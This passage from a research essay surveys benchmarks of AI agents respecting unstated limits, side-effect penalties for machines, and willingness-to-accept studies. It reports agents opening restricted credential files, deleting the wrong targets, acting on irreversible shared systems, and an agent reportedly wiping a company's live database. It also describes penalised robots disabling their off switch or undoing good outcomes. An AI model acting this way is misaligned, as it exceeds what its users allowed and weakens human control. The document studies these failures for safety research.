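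### Limits an agent could find by looking

A person's wording often hints at what they leave unsaid, as when they describe an elaborate workaround for a simple problem. But an agent carrying out a task may have to look for limits the request doesn't hint at. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested this in *Implicit Intelligence* with 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone.

In one scenario, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can listen to a podcast together with one earbud each. In stereo, each would hear only one channel of the recording, and the phone is set to play louder on the right. The agent has to switch the sound to mono, centre the balance and restart the podcast, because switching to mono pauses it. The user mentions none of this, but the agent can find all of it by checking the settings. Other scenarios involve more serious damage. A user who asks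 an agent to delete old documents to free up space does not want to lose the only copy of something important.

An agent passed a scenario only if it met every requirement. GPT-5.2 Pro did best of the 16 models tested, passing 48.3% of the scenarios and meeting an average of 72.7% of the requirements in each. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios, while its successor GPT-5.1 passed only 20.5%. Extra reasoning time added at most 1.5 percentage points.

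Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which the agent failed some requirements even though it could have found the information it needed. Agents often acted on what they saw first, without checking the calendar or the other settings. They also changed settings without checking whether the change should be temporary. These failures reflect how carefully the agents looked more than what they knew about human values. An agent may know that people hate losing their only copy of a file and still not check for a backup.

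The 48.3% does not measure how often agents respect unstated limits in everyday use, because the scenarios were selected for difficulty. A program kept revising each draft scenario until a leading model failed it or the attempts ran out. The researchers then kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. If they had discarded nine scenarios that every model passed for each one they kept, the best model would have passed about 95% of the combined set. Developers have also since replaced the models that did best, so the score describes models from early 2026 and is weak evidence about current ones.

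*AURA* (2026) tests one way of having an agent think about unstated needs before it starts. The agent first estimates the gap between a user's literal question and what the user probably needs, then uses the estimate to decide how much to investigate. On 100 questions, this raised the score for covering unstated needs by only 0.07.

Guessing more freely can also lead a model to make unsuitable suggestions. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) used a language model to suggest things that an organisation might want from its software but had not asked for. Some suggestions could look plausible but not fit the organisation's tools and data, so the paper recommends that experts vet them. In one kind of error, the model took a speaker's "right?" as a sign that they wanted to automate a task that was already automatic.

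### Limits that appear nowhere in the task

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, removed information from tasks to see what agents would do without it. They started with 48 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or setting permissions on a directory, and made seven versions of each. One version includes all the information the agent needs. In the other six, the goal, the context or the limits are either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models with each of four *harnesses*, the programs that manage a model's input and run the tools it calls. Each combination attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

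A program checked whether each agent completed the task and whether it complied with the limits in the full version, including limits that its own version left out. A run counted as a success only if the agent did both. Huang and colleagues also estimated how many runs would have succeeded if every agent that asked a question had received all the missing information.

| What the agent was missing | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked a question | Estimated success with answers |
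|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Clear limits (ambiguous) | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Any statement of the limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Without the limits, agents completed 77.5% of their runs, about the same as before, but compliance fell from 98.7% to 4.7%. None of these 2,880 runs completed the task within the limits.

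The appendices of *AM-Bench* give reason to doubt that the agents could have inferred the limits, so this may be weaker evidence than it looks that models do not know what goes unsaid. The full version of the meeting task forbids the agent to open protected profiles or validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these contain private data and credentials and that the agent does not need them. The version without limits drops the ban and the warnings, and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opened the validation packet was following its instructions, as a human assistant probably would have, but the program marked this as a violation.

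The recipe for these versions, much the same for every task, was to remove warnings, describe restricted tools in less detail and keep those tools available under plausible names. It allowed but did not require an invitation to look at restricted material. A few names may have hinted at the limit. One restricted tool in the directory task had "shadow audit packet" in its name, which might have made a careful agent hesitate. In most tasks, though, an agent probably had little or no basis for inferring the limit.

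The 4.7% therefore shows how much the agents depended on a written limit, not that models are ignorant of what people usually want kept private. In 33 tasks where restricted tools of both kinds were available throughout, one combination of model and harness exposed sensitive data in none of 99 runs with full instructions and in 98 of 99 without the limits. Whatever the model had learned from text about protecting credentials did not stop the agent from opening a file that nothing marked as sensitive.

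Even the ambiguous version is a somewhat unfair test. In the meeting task, it forbids the agent to retrieve clearly secret material, but describes the validation packet as "used to complete the final submission". To comply, an agent would have to suspect that a file it apparently needed contained secrets. Compliance still averaged 46.6% with this partial warning, well above the rate with no warning.

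An agent dealing with a background interest may be in much the same position as one in the version without limits. The request does not mention the interest, and nothing in the surroundings suggests that it is at stake. But if the interest is familiar, such as breathable air, the agent can recognise the danger once it works out what its action would do. It cannot do the same with a "validation packet" that has no description, because it lacks the information to work out the effects.

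### Higher stakes, same behaviour

A better test of whether agents act on what they know would give them a sign of danger they could understand. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, did this with 69 tasks in running software, such as deleting old branches of code or undoing a release. They based each task on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the way a tool behaves. They worded each task in 32 ways, for a total of 2,208 prompts, varying how clearly the prompt stated the action and identified the target, and how far a mistake would spread.

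When agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination of model and software. The abstract presents this range as a share of all runs, but that share was 27.0% to 46.3% once runs in which the agent did nothing are included. Unclear targets caused most of these errors. When agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs with a fully specified target, but in only 8.6% of runs with the vaguest target.

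The amount of damage a mistake could do made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained, and in 64.0% when it would spread through a shared or live system and nobody could undo it. There are many public warnings about this danger. One source for the tasks was the software company GitLab's accidental deletion of its live database in 2017. In 2026, an agent working on a test system reportedly deleted the live database and backups of the company PocketOS, disrupting the car rental businesses that relied on it. The models in the study could probably have explained why a live system requires more care, but they acted almost as often when one was at risk.

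This evidence has limits. The models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex 5.1 Mini, were small or are no longer current, and they ran without the human approval that many users require. The sign of danger was a change in the wording of the request, with only two levels. Still, the result held for all five combinations of model and software.

Agents overstepped most often in tasks that involved shared systems, such as those that route traffic or monitor a service. In the two groups of such tasks, they went beyond what was needed in 59.8% and 77.2% of runs, compared with at most 37.6% in the other groups. A change to a shared system can affect much more than what the user named. Steady power and clean air also depend on shared systems, so an agent with a narrow task could damage them without touching anything its user would think to mention.

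### Why agents rarely ask about limits

An agent that doesn't know a limit could ask about it, but when limits were unstated in *AM-Bench*, agents asked questions in only 4.9% of runs. Full answers would have led to success in about 65% of those runs, but would have raised the overall success rate only from zero to 3.2%, and compliance from 4.7% to 9.4%. When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs, and answers would have nearly tripled the success rate.

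These estimates are generous. For each run in which the agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues substituted the average result of the same model and harness under full instructions, which ignores any limit the agent had already broken before it asked. How often agents asked also depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with the harness NullClaw and in about 10% with each of the others.

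Goals and limits differ because an agent without a goal cannot finish, so it has a reason to stop and ask, while an agent without a limit can carry on with no sign that anything is missing. Similarly, Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but that a greater risk of damage hardly changed how often they asked. They suggest that an unclear target gives the agent a definite question, such as which of three branches to delete, while a sign of danger does not.

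Agents that do ask questions still miss requirements. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build software for businesses, people drew out 83% of a task's requirements, while the best model drew out 65%. Better ways of choosing questions may narrow that gap, but an agent has to suspect there is an unstated limit before it looks for a question about it.

### Interests that no text describes

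A researcher had to write down every limit in these tests before a program could check it, so the tests cover only limits that somebody had thought of. A high score would show that a model can apply things people already know they want. That would be valuable, since people know they want breathable air, steady power and not to be followed everywhere, and have written about losing each of them. For interests like these, the main problem is getting agents to look for the danger and act on what they know.

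A machine might also threaten something in a way that no text describes. Suppose a new industrial process releases a gas that nobody has made before. Nobody has written that they don't want this gas at home, but many have described what happens when people can't breathe. A model that can work out that the gas displaces oxygen only needs to connect the two, like the tenant who understood why nobody may light a barbecue indoors. Success with familiar limits is some evidence that a model can do this. No text described the particular phone in *Implicit Intelligence* with its sound set to the right, so the agents had to combine a general wish to hear the podcast with facts they found themselves.

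The evidence is much weaker when the interest itself is missing from the text. Someone in 1800 would have had no reason to write that they wanted to walk through a crowd without every stranger being able to look up their name, though they might have cared a great deal if anyone had been able to take that away. Books of the time described spies, gossip and the relief of being unknown in a large city, and a very good reader might have inferred the interest from these. But a reader could also have learned narrower lessons, such as not opening other people's letters, and never applied them to faces in a crowd. Language models often made this kind of mistake in the test by Ashkinaze and colleagues.

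Researchers could test this by training a model only on text from before some threat existed and asking it which new inventions people would object to and why. If it predicted the objections, that would be evidence that text can reveal interests nobody has stated. Researchers can't run this test on an ordinary language model using past threats, because its training data already includes the objections, and nobody can yet check its predictions about future threats.

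Until someone runs such a test, a model's success at respecting familiar limits is weak evidence that it would respect undescribed ones, and results from *AM-Bench* suggest that a failure would be hard to notice. When nothing in the task pointed to a limit, agents asked a question in about one run in twenty and usually finished the task. An interest that no text describes would be missing from their training as well as from the task, so even less would prompt them to stop.

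## The view that a machine should preserve what it cannot learn

If some interests leave no evidence, a designer could stop trying to learn them all and have the machine leave things alone unless its task requires a change. A robot that never alters the air doesn't need to learn that people breathe it. The main argument for this approach, from Amodei and colleagues, is that the world already suits people fairly well, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. For example, people can breathe the present air, but most other possible mixtures of gases would kill them within minutes.

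This argument is about odds, so it can't show that any particular change would be bad. It also applies only loosely to side effects, which are by-products of a task rather than random changes. But a learner can apply it just by observing how the world is, without working out why people like it that way.

### The frame problem

Researchers in logic have met a similar difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* traces to a 1969 paper by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. Suppose a program has rules stating that painting an object changes its colour and that moving an object changes its position. If someone paints a box blue and then moves it to the garden, the program can conclude that the box is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because its rules don't rule out that the move changed the colour. Programmers can add a statement for every property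 that each action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need almost 100,000 statements.

Instead of listing everything an action leaves unchanged, logicians usually assume by default that a property stays the same unless there is evidence to the contrary. A designer worried about side effects can use a similar default to replace an equally long list of things the machine should leave alone. But the designer is telling the machine to keep the vase whole, whereas logicians are only predicting that it will stay whole.

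### Measuring change

Most proposals subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

total reward = r − β·d(s, s′).

Here r is the task reward, s is the state of the world, s′ is a *baseline* state, d measures the difference between the two states, and β sets the weight given to that difference. The simplest version uses the starting state as the baseline and counts the features that differ, so it treats moving a chair and smashing a vase alike.

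Another version checks whether the machine could still get back to the baseline. This ignores the amount of damage, because after one broken vase the machine can't get back anyway, and breaking 99 more adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a measure that does depend on the amount. They define R(x; y) as the highest expected value of γ^N that the machine can achieve, where N is the number of steps from state x to state y and γ is 1 or slightly less. *Relative reachability* is then the average loss of reachability over all states y:

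d(s, s′) = average of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Each broken vase makes more states unreachable, so each adds to the penalty. In one test, a robot had to push a box out of its way. The quickest route left the box stuck in a corner, and a slightly longer one left it movable. The cruder measure penalised both routes equally because neither allowed an exact return to the start, so the robot took the quickest one. With relative reachability, it took the longer route.

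Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals, which don't have to include what the designer really wants. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises the machine for changing how well it could pursue those goals. Let Qᵢ(a) be the most reward the machine could go on to collect for goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(∅) the same after doing nothing for one step. Then

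penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)|

and the machine maximises

R(a) − λ · penalty(a) / Σ Qᵢ(∅).

Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. Its three auxiliary goals are to put flowers in the vase, keep the floor dry and recharge its battery.

| | Do nothing | Go through the vase | Go round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable for flowers | 10 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Attainable for a dry floor | 10 | 7 | 9.8 |
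| Attainable for recharging | 10 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Penalty | 0 | 13 | 0.6 |
| Penalty divided by 30 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Task reward | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total if λ = 0.67 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The robot goes round the vase, as it would for any λ between about 0.24 and 45. With a smaller λ it would break the vase, and with a larger one it would stay where it was.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses because a machine that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. In one test, robots penalised only for losses disabled their off switch, while a robot penalised for any change left it alone if it planned far enough ahead. Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough to keep the box out of the corner in the box test. They take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability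 to achieve others.

These measures track what the *machine* can still do, so they protect some interests better than others. A robot that follows someone from room to room for ten years can stop at any moment and do something else. It has lost almost no options, so it incurs almost no penalty, however much the person hates being followed.

### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the machine to do something else in the same place. The machine earns a bonus for keeping such tasks possible:

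bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s)].

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to complete that task from state s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. A robot that breaks a vase loses the bonus for every task that needs the vase.

The bonus also gives the machine an incentive to hoard. In a simulated restaurant, a robot took sushi off a conveyor belt before it reached a diner, because a future task might need it. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compared the robot with an imaginary one that had done nothing. If the real robot needs n steps for a future task and the imaginary one needs n′, the real robot receives only γ^max(n, n′) for that task. The imaginary robot can't reach sushi that the diner has eaten, so the real robot gains no bonus by taking it off the belt. In worlds without chance events, this method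 creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

With this correction, the robot avoided both interference and side effects in every small test. A puzzle with three boxes was too big for the exact method, so a neural network approximated the bonus. That robot caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for a robot without the bonus.

### What the designer had in mind

*Inverse reward design*, the method behind the lava-avoiding robot, reaches caution by another route. It treats a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, but only in the situations she had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer with true weights w* writes down weights w with probability

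P(w | w*) ∝ exp(β · E[w*·φ]),

where φ counts the features the robot would encounter if it followed w in the training world, and β reflects how good she is at writing reward functions. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work back from w to w*. They compare this to how a listener takes "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all are, since a speaker who meant all would have said so. *Active Inverse Reward Design*, a follow-up, adds that the true reward function need not be one the designer was able to write. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) therefore leaves room for interests she had no term for.

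Planning for the worst of the plausible weights, as that robot did, doesn't always lead to caution. In the earlier example, option A saved one hour and kept the air, option B changed nothing, and option C saved five hours but ruined the air. Suppose the robot judges each option by its lowest possible score. Option A scores 1 if air is worthless and 101 if it is precious, so its lowest score is 1. Option C scores 5 either way, so the robot picks C. If the robot first subtracts option B's score from each option's score, A scores 1 either way, while C scores 5 or −95, so the robot picks A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that this kind of planning needs a reference point. Of the three reference points they tried, the average features of the training world worked best.

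The method also assumes that the designer's written reward function leads to the behavior she wants in the training world. As Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018, it doesn't prevent side effects that the reward function already causes there. If a vase stood in the training room and the designer forgot to mention it, the robot would infer that she didn't mind losing it.

### Which baseline to compare with

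Every one of these methods needs a baseline, and the obvious ones all cause trouble.

| Baseline | What the machine compares the world with | Example of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the machine started | It takes sushi away from a diner |
| Inaction | The world if it had never acted | It rescues a vase, then puts it back in danger |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if it had skipped its latest action | It leaves a door open, and the wind breaks a vase |

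With a starting-state baseline, the machine resists changes made by people and nature as well as its own. In the example of an inaction baseline, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the unbroken vase counts as a lasting change and the robot is penalized for it. After collecting its reward, the robot puts the vase back on the belt to end the penalty.

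A stepwise baseline penalises each action only once, which removes the reason to put the vase back but also the reason to shut a door. A robot going shopping incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the front door, because it predicts that the wind will break the vase. Shutting the door saves the vase but doesn't remove the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues favoured stepwise comparisons in their 2018 paper, but in 2020 they recommended comparing from the start of the task.

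Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that a good baseline would let a machine undo some effects but not others. The machine should shut the door it opened only as a means to its task, but leave the vase off the belt, because saving the vase was the reason for the task. They suggest using a map of causes and effects to find what follows from reaching the goal, and forbidding the machine to undo those effects. This could work for tasks with a clear end point. But the map doesn't show which of those effects people wanted, so the rule would also preserve any harm that followed from reaching the goal.

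### Changes that people want

A penalty on change also discourages good changes. The standard reply is that the task reward can outweigh the penalty, so the machine would still break eggs to make an omelette but wouldn't break a vase to save a few steps. This works when side effects bring the machine only small gains. If ruining the air saves a great deal of time, a penalty small enough to permit the omelette may be too small to protect the air.

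Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where the machine earns reward for production and incurs a penalty for each kilogram of waste. One reaction releases a lot of harmless oxygen, and another releases a little poison. The machine chooses the second because the poison weighs less. A heavier penalty eventually shuts the plant down, but no penalty weight makes the machine choose the first reaction. Such a penalty would also discourage the plant from capturing carbon dioxide, even at no cost. The toy train that stopped for lack of a battery failed in a similar way.

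Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the machine does something useful. In their tests, robots with λ above 1 never reached the goal, because reaching it ended the run and so removed every other option. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range may be so narrow that the designer misses it, and the machine goes straight from doing nothing to doing harm. The designer could instead give more weight to the effects that matter most, but would need to know which those are.

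### Interests that need upkeep

Some interests are safe only because somebody keeps working to protect them. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which would crash if the driver stopped steering at any moment. If the machine's penalty is measured against a baseline of doing nothing, it incurs no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, because the car crashes in that baseline.

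Steady power depends on upkeep in the same way. Suppose a machine takes over running a grid from human staff and is rewarded for cutting costs. The lights would go out if it did nothing, so a blackout matches the inaction baseline and incurs no penalty. Under attainable utility preservation, the machine may even be penalized for keeping the lights on. A starting-state baseline would protect the supply, but it would also make the machine interfere with the diner's sushi.

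In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues reply that the baseline shows what happens by default, not what is safe. The machine doesn't cause bad default outcomes, so they aren't its side effects. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it doesn't help people who have handed the job to the machine and sent home the staff who used to do it.

A better reply defines inaction as Armstrong and Levinstein do in their 2017 paper on low-impact machines, which several of these researchers cite. They compare outcomes with a world in which nobody ever switched the machine on. In that world the staff would still be running the grid, so a blackout would count as a change. The comparison gets harder as the years pass, because the machine has to estimate what a workforce that no longer exists would have done.

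Designers can also use a policy they know to be safe, such as following the road, as the baseline. Lindner and colleagues warn that writing such a policy takes expert knowledge and isn't always feasible. The policy also protects only what the expert thought to maintain.

### People whom the present suits badly

The lodger who hates the walking camera lives in a home that suits her landlord. A machine that preserves the home would preserve the camera as well as the vase. If its baseline is the home's starting state, it would even have a reason to switch the camera back on after she turned it off.

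The inaction baselines avoid that last problem because they don't count changes that other people make on their own. Turner and colleagues say their stepwise version aims to allow for people's responses. A defender of preservation can add that people remain free to improve their own lives and to have the machine improve them. This freedom helps the lodger less than her landlord, because he gives the machine its orders.

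The argument from random change still applies to her in part. She needs air as much as he does, and scrambling the whole house would hurt them both. But the argument gives her little reason to oppose small changes to arrangements other people made for themselves. Amodei and colleagues accept that avoiding side effects is only a stand-in for avoiding harm to other people's interests, and that nobody needs to prevent a side effect everyone likes. They suggest modeling everyone the machine affects, which would require evidence of those people's interests.

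### Features missing from the description

A penalty can cover only what the machine's description of the world includes. If the description has no entry for air quality, a room with good air and a room with foul air are the same state, so the distance between them is zero. Random auxiliary goals don't help, because they are defined over the same states.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, trace many real accidents to gaps of this kind. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida, for example, ran over animal mess and kept cleaning, smearing it around the house. They also point out that a robot may detect that it scratched a wall but have no information that anyone minds. Preservation works well in that case because a penalty on change discourages the scratch even without that information.

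Adding more features creates the opposite problem. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how the machine describes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a related objection to the logicians' default. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on, so switching on the fridge changes every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. Whether most actions leave most things unchanged depends on which properties are on the list.

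Any movement may eventually alter the weather, so a machine that predicts very accurately could calculate that everything it does has an enormous impact, and therefore do nothing. Lindner and colleagues discuss two remedies from Armstrong and Levinstein. The first is to use a coarser description that ignores small differences, though tiny causes can still have large effects. The second is to compare probabilities instead of single futures. A robot crossing a room may change whether it rains on a given day next year, but it hardly changes the chance of rain. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of nobody who had built this into a working penalty.

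Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer some evidence that a machine can be cautious about a feature nobody has named. In a harder version of their test, the robot had 50 numerical readings for each square and no label for lava, yet it mostly avoided the lava when the designer's reward function used the readings directly. It did worse when a program first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target and the reward function used those labels. The robot then had to find weights on the raw readings that would explain routes planned from the labels, and work out how far to trust those weights. A robot could be equally cautious about foul air, but only if one of its sensors responded to it.

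### Side effects in language-model agents

From 2018 to 2020, experiments with these penalties mostly used grids with a few dozen squares. Language-model agents act through email, calendars and databases, where nobody can list every state or work out how reachable each one is. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to such agents by having several overseers, such as weaker models, score each action against a cautious default.

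Other work focuses on irreversible actions. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) aims to bound the probability that an agent triggers such an action, for example by deleting a database or wiring a payment, before its task ends. Developers replace AI models within months, so the method models the software around the agent and doesn't depend on which AI model controls it. It needs data from earlier runs, which would be scarce for an action that no agent has taken before.

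Researchers have also measured how often agents cause side effects when nothing restrains them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program checked whether each agent completed the task and whether it did anything the user hadn't authorised, such as contacting the wrong person. Agents overstepped in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and 8.4% otherwise. Some models overstepped 4.7 times as often as others that completed a similar share of tasks, so a model's success rate is a poor guide to how often it oversteps.

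This test checks what the user allowed rather than what changed. It avoids the omelette problem, because a request for an omelette authorises breaking eggs, and it needs no imaginary world for comparison. But a user can authorise an action without knowing its effects. An agent with permission to set a building's ventilation schedule could turn the fans off at night to save electricity, and the test would allow this even if people were asleep inside.

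## The view that people can be asked what they would refuse to lose

Before an agent turns off a building's fans for the night, it could ask the residents whether they would accept stale air for a lower bill. They may never have made a choice that depended on the air, but they can imagine the loss and answer. On this view, an agent doesn't have to wait for a real threat to an interest, because it can describe one and ask people what they would do.

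In the choice model, such a question supplies the variation that everyday choices lack. The weight on air cancelled because every option left the air intact, but it no longer cancels if the person is asked to choose between option A, which saves an hour and keeps the air, and option C, which saves five hours and ruins it. The learner that ruined the air had given a 3% probability to a weight of 100 and 97% to a weight of zero. If the person says they would turn down C, and the learner trusts that answer as much as a real choice, the probability of a weight of 100 rises to 63% and the learner leaves the air alone.

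Questions can also set an upper limit on a weight, which refusals alone can't do. An interviewer can raise the offer to 50 hours, then 500, without anyone losing any air. Someone with a weight of 10 would accept 50 hours, while someone with a weight of 100 would refuse until the offer passed about 100 hours.

### Paying to get something and being paid to give it up

Economists ask about value in two ways. *Willingness to pay* (WTP) is the most a person would pay to get something, and *willingness to accept* (WTA) is the least they would take to give it up. Let u(m, q) be how well off a person is with an amount of money m and a good q, where q is 1 if they have the good and 0 if they don't. The two amounts then satisfy

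u(m − WTP, 1) = u(m, 0) and u(m + WTA, 0) = u(m, 1).

Rotteveel, Lambooij and colleagues (2020), in *Valuing Healthcare Goods and Services*, explain that willingness to pay (WTP) suits decisions about gains and willingness to accept (WTA) suits decisions about losses. People already have the things their background interests protect, so WTA is usually the better measure. Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, credit the economist Jack Knetsch with a similar point, that analysts tend to value the environment by what people would pay even though its quality can mostly only get worse.

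Willingness to pay is also limited by what a person has, so a poor person's willingness to pay for breathable air is small however much they need it. Willingness to accept has no such limit, and some people refuse to name any price. Horowitz and McConnell report that a few researchers dropped the answers of people who would not accept the trade under any condition. Horowitz and McConnell left one study out of their own analysis because 81% of its participants had answered that way.

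When someone refuses to give something up at any price, an economist can't average the answer, but a machine could treat it as a constraint. The machine would still have to check what the person meant, since some people refuse because they dislike putting a price on the thing at all.

### Mugs and tokens

Standard economic theory predicts that WTP and WTA will be almost equal when the sums are small compared with a person's income. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tested this in small markets among students. In their first experiment, 44 students at Cornell University traded tokens that the experimenters would exchange for cash, in an amount that differed from student to student. Half the students started with a token. If owning a token doesn't change what it is worth to someone, about half the tokens should change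 hands. Over three rounds, the students made 33 trades, the number the theory predicted.

The experimenters then gave every other student a Cornell coffee mug that sold for $6 in the bookstore, and ran four more markets under the same rules. The theory predicted 11 trades each time, but the students made 4, 1, 2 and 2. The median owner wanted $5.25 for a mug, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75. Trade in tokens had gone as predicted, so neither confusion about the rules nor the effort of trading can explain the difference.

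Another experiment, with 77 students, separated reluctance to sell from reluctance to buy. Some students were sellers, some were buyers, and some were choosers, who had no mug and said at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Sellers and choosers would both go home with either a mug or the cash. The median value was $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. Most of the gap between sellers and buyers therefore came from reluctance to part with the mug.

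Kahneman and colleagues call this the *endowment effect* and attribute it to *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020), in *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market*, attribute much of it to people's ideas of a good deal. In either case, a machine could get different answers depending on how it asks. If it asks people to choose between clean air and money as though they had neither, they may value the air at less than half of what they would accept in exchange for giving up the air they have. The second question is closer to what the machine would actually do, which is take away something they already have.

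A mug is very different from breathable air, but Kahneman and colleagues expect the endowment effect to be almost certain when someone is selling something they bought to use and can't easily replace. They expect no reluctance to sell from an owner who can buy an identical item for less.

### How large the gap is

Horowitz and McConnell collected 45 studies of goods ranging from chocolates to nuclear waste sites. The mean ratio of willingness to accept (WTA) to willingness to pay (WTP) was about seven, but the median was only 2.6 because a few very large ratios pulled up the mean. They had already removed a ratio of 2,858 from a study of salmonella contamination. The ratio tended to be higher for goods less like those people buy in ordinary markets.

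*A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) confirmed that pattern. Rotteveel and colleagues report its overall ratio as 3.28, with 5.09 for health and safety and 6.23 for environmental goods. Their own review of healthcare found a smaller gap, with estimates between 1.58 and 1.86. Healthcare matters a lot to people, so importance alone doesn't seem to produce a wide gap.

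Loss aversion probably accounts for only part of the larger ratios. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average coefficient of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Losing €100 would feel about as bad as gaining €196 feels good. This ratio is close to the one between sellers and choosers in the mug experiment, but well below 6.23. Even if people also felt the money they paid as a loss, which would square the coefficient, the ratio would be only about 3.8.

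The economist Michael Hanemann offered another explanation in 1991, which does not involve loss aversion. *WTA-WTP Disparity* (Frondel, Sommer and Tomberg, 2019) summarises his argument that the gap should be small for a good with close substitutes and can be large for a good without them.

Suppose a woman's well-being is her money multiplied by the quality of her air, because money is of little use to someone who can hardly breathe. She has €100, and the air quality is either 1 (good) or 0.1 (bad). If the air is bad, she would pay up to €90 to make it good, since €10 with good air leaves her as well off as €100 with bad air. If the air is good, she would need €900 to accept bad air, since €1,000 with bad air leaves her as well off as €100 with good air. The least she would accept (her WTA) is therefore ten times the most she would pay (her WTP), even though she gives losses no extra weight.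 If the quality could fall to zero, she would pay all her money to prevent it, and no amount of money would compensate her for it.

If money were a perfect substitute for good air, and good air were always worth €20 to her, both amounts would be €20. A machine that treated every high WTA as an irrational attachment, and corrected for it, would make its biggest mistakes about goods that nothing can replace, which include many background interests.

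### What households would take for a power cut

Households don't usually buy electricity reliability separately, so they have no price to go by. In *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991) studied how households value reliability and found that these valuations depended substantially on the service each household already had.

Frondel and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 German households in the winter of 2015 to 2016 and divided them at random into two groups. They asked the first group whether they would accept €3, €6 or €9 a month to let the grid operator cut off their power once a year, without notice, for up to four hours. They asked the second group whether they would pay one of those amounts to avoid such a cut. Afterwards, they asked everyone how likely their supplier was to ever make such an offer.

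| Households | Average WTA per month | Average WTP per month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | €7.47 | €2.10 | 3.56 |
| Those who thought the offer at least moderately likely | €6.65 | €2.83 | 2.35 |
| Those who thought it unlikely | €7.58 | €1.99 | 3.81 |

The households' true willingness to accept (WTA) is probably a good deal higher than €7.47 a month. Only 23.7% of them accepted €9 a month, or €108 a year, for at most four hours without power. To be conservative, Frondel and colleagues capped each household's WTA at €9, so their estimate is close to the maximum their method could give.

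About 64% of the households had not had an outage of half an hour or more in the previous five years. Steady power was almost a background interest for them, yet most could say whether they would accept the deal. Experience of outages made no significant difference to either amount. This supports the idea that people can judge a loss they haven't recently suffered, at least when the loss is short and familiar.

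The same kind of question works for free things. People usually don't pay to use a search engine, so their spending doesn't show how much they value it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked people how much money they would accept to give up free online services.

### Whether imagined answers can be trusted

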